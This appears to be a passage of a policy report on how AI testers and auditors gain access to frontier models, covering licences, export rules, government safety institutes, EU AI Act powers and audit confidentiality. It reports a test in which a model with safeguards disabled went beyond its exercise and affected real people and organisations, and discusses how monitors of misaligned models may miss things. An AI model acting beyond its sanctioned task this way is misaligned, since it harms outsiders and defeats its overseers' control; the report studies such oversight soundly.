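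Access controls can block legitimate testers but fail to stop people who get a copy elsewhere. On Hugging Face, rejected applicants can't apply again unless the owner of the model or dataset changes their status. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, a user asks Meta to reset a rejected request so that they can submit a corrected one. A medical group that screens applicants complained that they couldn't see why it had rejected them, even when the problem was a mistake in the form.

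### Licences that software can read

Machine-readable licences could automate some of this checking. The System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), a standard from the Linux Foundation, gives common licences short identifiers such as "MIT" and "Apache-2.0". A company can set its software to block any component whose licence identifier is not on an approved list. SPDX version 3.0, released in 2024, added ways to describe AI models and datasets.

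An identifier names a licence but doesn't turn its conditions into rules that software can apply. Many AI models have custom licences, for which SPDX lets people create their own reference and attach the text. Software can then flag the model for a lawyer, but it can't determine from the reference whether a tester may remove the safeguards. It also can't detect whether a label is wrong, which is a serious weakness because many labels on AI models and datasets are wrong or missing.

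The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) goes further by describing a licence's conditions. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, approved it in 2018. An ODRL policy can list permissions, prohibitions and duties, and limit them by date, place, purpose or number of uses. For example, a dataset's owner could permit copying for security research until the end of 2027 and require the user to delete the data afterwards.

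Software can reliably enforce a licence's date limit if the data stays on a server that the owner controls. It can't enforce a limit on purpose as reliably, because it can only compare the purpose the user declares with what the policy allows. On the user's own machine, enforcing even the date limit depends on the user choosing to run software that obeys the policy. The policy language ODRL also can't settle what an ambiguous licence means. Someone translating a ban on "circumventing safeguards" into ODRL would have to decide whether it covers research, and the owner might disagree.

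Both formats are therefore most useful to people who want to comply, and neither would slow down an attacker. A testing firm with hundreds of models and datasets could use them to find the ones that need legal review much faster than by reading every licence.

### Who can lift a block

A blocked tester first has to find out which rule is responsible, because a different person controls each kind of exception. OpenAI's onboarding guide warns that a refusal could mean a missing approval, a wrong key, the wrong model name or a limit in the usage policy. It recommends first sending a harmless request, such as a request to summarise a short security checklist. If that also fails, the problem is probably in the set-up.

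| What blocks the tester | Who can make an exception | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| A role | The employer's administrator | Minutes, once the administrator agrees |
| A licence or terms of service | The model's owner | From a day to indefinitely |
| An export rule | The US Commerce Department | Usually weeks or months |

A role is the easiest control to change because the firm can do it without outside approval. OpenAI says role changes in ChatGPT take about 10 minutes to apply, and changes to API projects take up to about 15. However, an administrator can only grant access that the firm already has. If OpenAI has approved the firm only for Daybreak Blue, the administrator cannot give an analyst access to Daybreak Red.

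To get a licence, the tester has to persuade the owner, who usually has no duty to reply. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* told users to expect approval within one working day for a routine request to download a Llama model under its standard licence. But permission to do something the licence forbids needs a separate agreement, and an owner who dislikes the proposed test can refuse. The hosting site can't overrule the owner, and it may not recognise an approval given elsewhere. Shao, in *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, reported getting Meta's approval through Meta's site and still being unable to download the model from Hugging Face.

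The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, must resolve an export licence application or refer it to the president within 90 days of registering it. According to a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and the department had lost roughly 20% of its staff.

Some exporters report much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents said their average review took more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with the worst delays had the most reason to take part. But the official average may understate many companies' waits if it counts only finished applications. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness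 with China* (2026) mentions applications pending for one to two years.

These figures cover exports of all kinds, so they give only a rough idea of how long a licence for access to an AI model would take. Some organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days, but only because the government changed its order after working closely with Anthropic. An individual tester doesn't have that influence over the government, and the developer, as the exporter, would normally have to apply for the licence. It has little reason to do so for one foreign researcher if an American can run the same test.

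## Access for government testers and independent auditors

Government testing bodies and a few private auditors get access that an individual tester would struggle to negotiate. Developers let them test models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed, and occasionally show them internal documents. In the United States and Britain, this access depends on voluntary agreements whose terms are mostly secret. The European Union can legally demand access, but this power may not apply before a model is released.

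### What official testers get

In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings.

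Testers need access to a model both with and without its safeguards. They use the version with safeguards to find out how hard the model's refusals are to get past, and the version without them to measure how much the model would help an attacker who succeeded.

In September 2025 OpenAI described how Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the company's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers internal policy guidance, versions of the model with some protections turned off, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. An outsider sees only a refusal, but someone who can read that reasoning learns why an attack failed and can improve the next one. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

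Anthropic has given the institute similar access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards disabled, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it normally did, but has since changed that practice. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Before handing over a model without safeguards, a developer therefore has good reason to ask how the tester will contain it.

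The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August, although the incident reflected badly on the test as well as the model. Disclosures like this affected Anthropic's own conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

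Much official testing gets less publicity. CAISI published its assessment of China's GLM-5.2, which anyone could download, but not its findings on Fable 5's safeguards. When a member of the British parliament asked which companies had given the institute early access, the minister declined to give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This secrecy may encourage developers to cooperate, but it also keeps the public from knowing which ones don't.

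The institute also cannot stop a release. In a House of Lords debate in June, a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the minister confirmed the institute had tested both. Anthropic may have fixed the most serious weaknesses before release, but under a voluntary agreement the company decides whether to do so.

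| Tester | Basis for access | What it may get | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards or none | CAISI, within largely secret agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | The institute, within largely secret agreements |
| European Commission | EU law | Access through an API, or to source code | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
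| Private auditors | Contracts with developers | Anything from API access to internal documents | Depends on the contract; the developer may redact |

### How Britain lost its early access

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. As before, Mythos was the version with looser safeguards, for vetted users only. Britain's institute had not tested Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic still used at least one outside tester, as the system card cites work by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models.

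On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), it covered the models launched that week.

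Stan (2026) noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official had confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". This policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June launch, unless the US government had finished its own tests first.

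On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, said that representatives of the president, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeated the Telegraph's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change.

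Butcher also says that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 because of the White House's instruction. That may be true, but the model came out more than three weeks before Politico revealed the request, so either the government had asked before the release or Anthropic had its own reasons. At the time, the company said only that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access.

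*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1, the gap was about 40 days even if the institute received the model as soon as the policy changed.

The American reason has some merit, because a head start gives American defenders time to patch, and each extra organisation that holds a model early gives spies another place to steal it from. But American companies were already using Mythos 5.1, so giving the British institute access would have added little to the risk of theft. The institute's testers had also found weaknesses in earlier models that Anthropic and OpenAI could then fix. A short American head start might be reasonable if the government published an end date. An open-ended request prevents foreign testers from planning and reduces scrutiny of models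 that people in their countries will soon use.

In early December 2026, Britain still relied on developers to give testers access voluntarily. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. He told MPs that the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the institute's evaluations as an offer of support to companies and announces no power to make them compulsory.

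### Would a legal power help?

According to Computer Weekly, a UK House of Commons committee raised concerns in 2024 about reports that the institute couldn't get some models before release, despite developers' promises at the Bletchley Park summit. The government later promised to establish the institute in law. But according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, so the law might not have let it compel them to cooperate.

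The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers over model access and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a developer might respond by launching late or not at all.

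The European Commission already has such a power. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer has complied with the Act, if the documents it has requested are not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to do the work. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

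The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By early December, no demand for access to a model had become public. The Commission may not need to make many formal demands, because the possibility of a fine gives developers a reason to cooperate with informal requests.

The power would not have solved Britain's problem in September. The Act covers models that a developer puts on the EU market, so it probably wouldn't cover one available only to American organisations. It also doesn't guarantee that officials can test a model before the public uses it. An American export order could also forbid a developer to give the Commission access while the Commission threatened to fine it for refusing.

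The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, covers timing in more detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests. Developers should also give some outside researchers free access after release, including to versions with the fewest safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

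The exception for failed searches is understandable, because few organisations can test for dangerous biology or advanced hacking. But the developer conducts the search, so it could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then report that nobody was available. The Commission would need to examine the terms the developer offered as well as the outcome of the search.

### What auditors need to see

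Evaluators usually test a model, while auditors also check what the company says about itself. For example, a company might claim that it monitors its staff's use of an unreleased model, and nobody can verify that by prompting the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors need more private information to support stronger conclusions.

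| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly a particular system | Much of what the company tells them | Yes; the best current practice |
| 2 | More private information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company tells them | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| 3 | The company's systems and processes in greater depth | Still less | No |
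| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception | Very little | No |

The private information could include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company uses its computers, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor who sees only the released model cannot check a company's claim that it has no stronger one in training. With the computer records, the auditor might see that half the company's chips are busy with an unexplained project and ask about it.

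An audit also goes out of date quickly, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Under the proposal, auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stopped being true. A certificate for Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have lapsed when Anthropic installed its new filter in June, even though the filter was an improvement.

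To protect secrets, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors at the developer's offices, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The full report would go to the developer's board and sometimes to regulators, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Banks and manufacturers already share secrets with auditors on similar terms. But each AI developer negotiates its own contract and can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish.

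METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI had given it sensitive information about the model, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR said none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. The extra information made the assessment better, but readers couldn't know whether the approval had changed the report's wording. Because METR disclosed the condition, they could at least allow for it.

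### What METR learned from withheld examples

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how much the private evidence can matter. The report, published in August with redactions, argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that Anthropic hasn't noticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent the worst harm from some kinds of misalignment.

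In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led it to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

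The overall rating stayed the same, but how long it will hold depends on the reason for it. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, the next model may be safe too, provided the monitoring keeps up, but if the risk is low only because the models aren't capable enough, each new release makes the rating harder to justify. Readers of the public version could therefore have accepted the correct rating for the wrong reason and expected it to hold for longer than it will.

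Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples. Details of what a monitoring system misses would help an attacker, and a future model could learn them if they ended up in its training data. But Anthropic also benefits when the public overestimates its monitoring. It sets its own redaction policy, which it revised shortly before publishing the report. METR reduced this problem by stating in its review which conclusion the withheld evidence supported, without revealing the evidence.

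METR's agreement with Anthropic is better evidence than the company's word alone. But METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement falls well short of the fourth level, where auditors could rule out serious deception.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told the prime minister on 30 November that Anthropic had "redacted a lot of the evidence published by an evaluator". Byrne did not name the evaluator but may have meant METR. His complaint is fair if the redactions hid embarrassing facts, but much weaker if they hid instructions for evading a monitor. No one outside Anthropic and the evaluator, including Byrne, can tell which from the published version.

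### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on what a company's staff are free to tell them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly for sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers had accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (SecurityWeek, 2026).

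Both accounts could be true. Staff can break a confidentiality rule because they believe their employer is hiding a danger, and an employer can enforce a sensible rule more eagerly against its critics. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether they had raised it inside the company first, and how OpenAI had treated other leaks. It would support OpenAI's case if they had shared details of an unpublished training method, and the researchers' case if they had shared evidence that the company had misled the public about a safety test.

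Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they will probably make other staff more careful about talking to outsiders. A contracted auditor can interview staff with the company's permission, but the staff may wonder what will happen to them afterwards. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, or to managers who can act on them, but not if they report to a private safety group. The House of Commons committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identifies in Britain.

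In an audit contract, a developer could promise to let staff answer the auditor's questions without a manager present, and not to punish them for truthful answers within the audit's scope. The nondisclosure agreement would still bind the auditor, so the company's secrets would be as safe as in the rest of the audit.

### Confidentiality without control

Some secrecy is necessary, because developers would show auditors less if they expected everything to be made public. But a developer's control over access can threaten an auditor's independence even if the developer never edits a report. An auditor that hopes to test the developer's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, especially if the developer also pays its fees.

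The contract can limit the developer's influence over the published report. It could let the developer remove specific secrets but not conclusions, and require the published version to state whether the missing material would make the findings more or less favourable. If the two sides disagreed about a redaction, someone else with access to the full report, such as a regulator, could decide. The developer could correct factual errors before publication, but only by a deadline, because a report published three months late may describe a model that is no longer in use.

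Choosing and paying the auditors is harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. It also proposes a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's AI Security Institute help set the standards for some auditors and that the national accreditation service certify firms that meet them. A certified firm that lost one client could more easily find another, so it would have less to fear from issuing an unfavourable report.

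The US government could also pay for independent assessment itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both help set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Because these centres depend on the government, though, they would find it harder to contradict the NSA than a developer.
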